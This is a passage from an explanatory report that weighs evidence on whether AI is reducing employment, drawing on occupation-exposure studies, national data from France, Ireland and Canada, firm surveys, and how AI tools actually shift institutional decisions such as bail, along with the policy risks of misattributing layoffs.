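### Employment data that ignore companies' reasons

Researchers can look for AI's effect on employment without relying on companies' explanations. They sort occupations by *exposure*, an estimate of how much of a job's work AI could do. If AI is reducing employment, highly exposed occupations should lose jobs faster, or add them more slowly, than others.

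*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) applied this method to records from the American payroll company ADP. It followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The researchers found no sign of widespread displacement.

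Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Separations became less common for this age group at both ends of the exposure scale, and fell at least as much at the exposed end. This makes it hard to use the study to confirm that AI caused the layoffs companies attribute to it. If AI did cause the gap, most of its effect belongs in the second part of the identity, among decisions that layoff announcements don't mention.

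By a rough calculation, that part could be at most 60,000 jobs in the sample, which covers only a small share of the US workforce. Fewer than one in ten workers in the sample were 22 to 25, so there were at most 500,000 of them. About 57% of them worked in the exposed occupations, where the shortfall was 21 points. But some of the young people who didn't get exposed jobs probably took others, which would widen the gap without increasing the number out of work. Employment for the whole age group fell by only about 2%.

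Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not estimated a causal effect. Exposure describes what AI could do in an occupation, and the payroll records don't show whether an employer used it. Any other shock to the same occupations after 2022 would produce the same gap.

They tested several such explanations by comparing young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with that in the least exposed fifth. Employment in the most exposed fifth fell behind by about 18 percentage points, and allowing for how strongly interest rates affect each occupation left this gap almost unchanged. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reports on research suggesting that working from home makes employers less willing to hire young people. Allowing for remote work reduced the gap only to 15 points.

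Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation made a bigger difference, cutting the gap by half to 9 points. With all three controls, the gap was 8 points, and the margin of error included zero. The market for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may do the kind of work graduates are hired for, in which case the control removes part of AI's real effect. The researchers found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, which somewhat supports the second explanation.

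Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that AI is not the most plausible cause of the fall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite them among the researchers who found that employment trends in exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall isn't just a return to normal. Using data on how people use Anthropic's Claude models, they also found that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to the model, and not where they mainly work alongside it. One would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, while explanations based on interest rates or remote work do not predict it.

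AI therefore probably explains some of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much. The study also can't detect effects that fall on exposed and unexposed jobs alike, such as a company that freezes all hiring to pay for data centers.

### France, Ireland and Canada

French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post from France's central bank by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, combines administrative hiring records with a survey of firms' AI use. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the difference shrinks with age.

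The exposed occupations now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year. If that number is the whole 28% fall, about a quarter of it would still have happened had these occupations followed the least exposed ones. AI or something else would have to account for the remaining hires, roughly 55,000. Permanent contracts also ended less often, down 23% among young people in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. Employers have fewer posts to fill when fewer people leave, so some of the fall in hires may reflect staff who stayed rather than jobs that disappeared.

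Bergeaud and colleagues also compared firms by how much they use AI and found no significant difference in total employment between firms reporting intensive use and other firms. This comparison tests the effect of AI more directly than comparing occupations does, but firms choose whether to adopt AI. If growing firms adopt it first, their growth could hide jobs that AI removed.

An Irish government report also found that firms had adjusted mainly through hiring, according to Gizmodo's *AI is starting to show an impact in early career jobs*. Employers rarely credit AI for jobs they never filled, but the same article reports that the global chairman of the accounting firm PwC cited AI as the reason it dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026. A count of layoffs would not include those jobs.

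The Canadian evidence points the other way. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of exposure to AI. A later study by the agency found little evidence that AI was behind the decline in youth hiring, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* notes that businesses have been hiring less since language models reached consumers, whether or not the jobs are exposed to AI, and mentions trade disputes and weak consumer confidence as other influences.

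If hiring falls in jobs where AI can do little of the work, something else must be reducing it, and that cause probably affects jobs more exposed to AI too. This is good evidence that AI isn't responsible for the whole decline, but AI could still be having a smaller effect on top of a weak economy.

### What executives report

Surveys rely on the reasons managers give, which may not be their real ones. But managers have less to gain from citing AI in an anonymous survey than in an announcement to investors.

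Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed about 7,000 French firms with at least 20 employees between February and April 2026. Generative AI was in use at 67% of the firms, but only 31% of those users said they had already seen productivity gains. On average, the firms surveyed expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. In Canada, almost 90% of firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment, according to Signal49.

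Banque de France (2026) examined answers from nearly 5,000 euro-area firms in late 2025 and found that heavier users of AI in manufacturing and services tended to expect *faster* employment growth. The apparent contradiction with the French forecast involves two different measures. Managers in the French survey predicted AI's effect on employment, while the euro-area analysis compared AI use with firms' overall hiring plans. A company with rising sales may both buy software and recruit. Neither result establishes what the same firms would have done without AI.

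The surveys make it doubtful that AI had replaced large numbers of workers by early 2026. They are weaker evidence about layoffs that companies justified by what AI would do in the future, since most firms expected the larger effects to come later. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) found in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that the first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT, the most exposed industries, but that companies sometimes used AI as cover for other reasons. It concluded that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

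### From tools installed to decisions changed

Outside employment, the most common figures measure adoption. Canadian HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?* reports that 35.9% of Canadian workers used generative AI at work in the year to March 2026. The share was 53.8% in highly exposed occupations that AI is likely to complement, such as doctors and engineers. These figures count a doctor who used a chatbot once that year to shorten an email the same as one who used it to check every diagnosis.

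Yu and Talwalkar separate three steps that adoption figures combine: an organization buys a tool, a person there chooses to consult it regularly, and that person sometimes replaces an initial judgment with the tool's answer. Suppose two-thirds of agencies own a tool, staff at half of those consult it, and it changes 6 of every 100 decisions where they do. A survey that counted ownership as use would show 67% of agencies using AI, but AI would be changing only 2% of decisions.

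The five studies of courts, immigration custody and university admissions described earlier measured the last step. The table gives the net shift they found, in percentage points. Four of them appeared in 2025 or 2026, though some of the decisions they examined are much older.

| Decision | Comparison | Net shift |
|---|---|---|
| Bail in Kentucky, low- and moderate-risk defendants | Before and after the law added a recommendation | 15 points |
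| Bail in Utah, where the tool recommended release without cash bail | Assessment hidden or visible | 8 points |
| Bail in Dane County | Agreement with the tool when its advice was hidden or visible | 6 points |
| Immigration custody | Before and after the tool stopped recommending release | 5 points |
| Admission to a selective university | Lower or higher rating shown | 0.4 points, possibly chance |

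Changes in opposite directions cancel out in a net shift, so the number of changed decisions could be higher than shown in every row. A small shift can also matter a great deal to the people it affects, as in immigration custody, where the 5 points were half of all releases.

The average of these rows, 7%, is not a reliable estimate of the share of institutional decisions that AI changes, because the rows compare different things and researchers can run such studies only where an organization cooperates or keeps good records. Every tool in the table is a statistical score or a set of written rules. Fluent arguments from a language model might persuade officials more often, or make them more suspicious. No row covers a bank or a hospital, where staff may treat advice differently because they learn sooner whether it was right.

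People in medicine and law also have different incentives to consult AI. Yu and Talwalkar interviewed 16 people who work in or closely study medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. One doctor said clinicians became more interested after their institution launched a secure, hospital-wide language model. One legal expert said it was now "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. The interviews help explain who uses AI, but they don't measure what share of decisions it changed.

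### Why unused and much-cited tools both mislead

Decoupling, the gap between an organization's official tools and what its staff do, can distort an estimate of AI's influence in either direction.

Studies can understate AI's influence where it is used if they include organizations that installed a tool but never use it. Suppose ten agencies install the same scoring system. Eight never open it, and at the other two it changes 15% of decisions. A researcher who averages across all ten will report an effect of 3%, and a legislator may conclude that scores hardly matter. The average is correct, but the effect on applicants at the two agencies that use the system is five times as large.

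Researchers can also study the wrong tool. Pennsylvania's judges ignored their official sentencing instrument, so researchers studying it would find almost no influence. If court staff were privately asking a chatbot to summarize case files, those researchers would miss it. The kind of embarrassment that Yu and Talwalkar's legal expert described gives people a reason to keep quiet about such use, so the AI they use privately may have more effect than the system named in the annual report.

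Frequent citation of a tool makes AI look powerful, even if the tool changed nothing. Officers who cite selectively can refer to such a tool in hundreds of letters. Companies create a similar impression when several of them attribute ordinary cost-cutting to AI in the same month. Journalists add up the announcements, and other executives may take the total as evidence that their competitors have automated. If some of them then cut jobs to keep up, a false account of AI's influence will have caused layoffs even though no software took over any work.

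### Influence that accuracy studies miss

Many evaluations test whether a tool predicts better than the people who use it. A tool that doesn't may still affect their decisions, because they can use it to protect themselves from blame. There is evidence that fear of blame affects bail decisions.

Suppose a bank finds that its credit model is exactly as accurate as its loan officers. Out of every 100 applicants, the officers approve 10 they would like to refuse, because they worry about complaints. The model recommends refusing 5 of those 10, and the officers now refuse them. AI has caused 5 extra refusals per 100 applications, which a study comparing the accuracy of the model and the officers would not detect.

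Citing AI can also increase the number of layoffs. A chief executive who wants to cut 400 jobs might dare to cut only 250 if the stated reason were falling profits. If a plausible story about automation lets the company cut all 400, the other 150 cuts should count as caused by AI, even if the software does none of the work and most people would call the whole announcement a pretext. Studies based on jobs' exposure to AI could miss these cuts too, because an executive can use the story to cut jobs that AI can't do.

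Nobody has measured how common this is, but it means that evidence of a weak or nonexistent tool is not enough to show that AI had no influence.

### What goes wrong in policy

Suppose Congress paid $10,000 for retraining to every worker whose employer blamed AI for a layoff. The 142,393 cuts would cost about $1.4 billion. If AI caused only 20% of them, about $1.1 billion would go to people who lost their jobs for other reasons. Those people may need help just as much, but the program would exclude workers whose employers had blamed falling orders. Lawmakers who thought AI was the main problem might also neglect weak demand or the movement of jobs abroad.

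If officials wrongly dismissed AI layoffs as a public relations story, they might stop looking for AI's effects on hiring. A 23-year-old whom nobody hired has no layoff notice to show, so a fund for laid-off workers would give them nothing, even if AI was the reason they weren't hired. Money for entry-level training or apprenticeships would reach more people in that position than aid tied to layoffs.

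The city council could make the same two mistakes about the lending agency, on a smaller scale. If it believes the letters and bans the tool, 560 of the 620 applicants will still be refused, and the council may think it has solved the problem. If it believes the officers, who say they make every decision themselves, it will leave the tool in place, and 60 people will keep losing loans because of the tool.

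Some policies depend less on knowing whether AI caused a decision. Unemployment benefits and retraining can go to anyone who loses a job, and an appeal can examine an applicant's file whether or not a score influenced the first decision. A fund that pays only when employers cite AI would give them and their workers a new reason to cite it, so the number of layoffs attributed to AI would rise even if AI displaced no additional workers.
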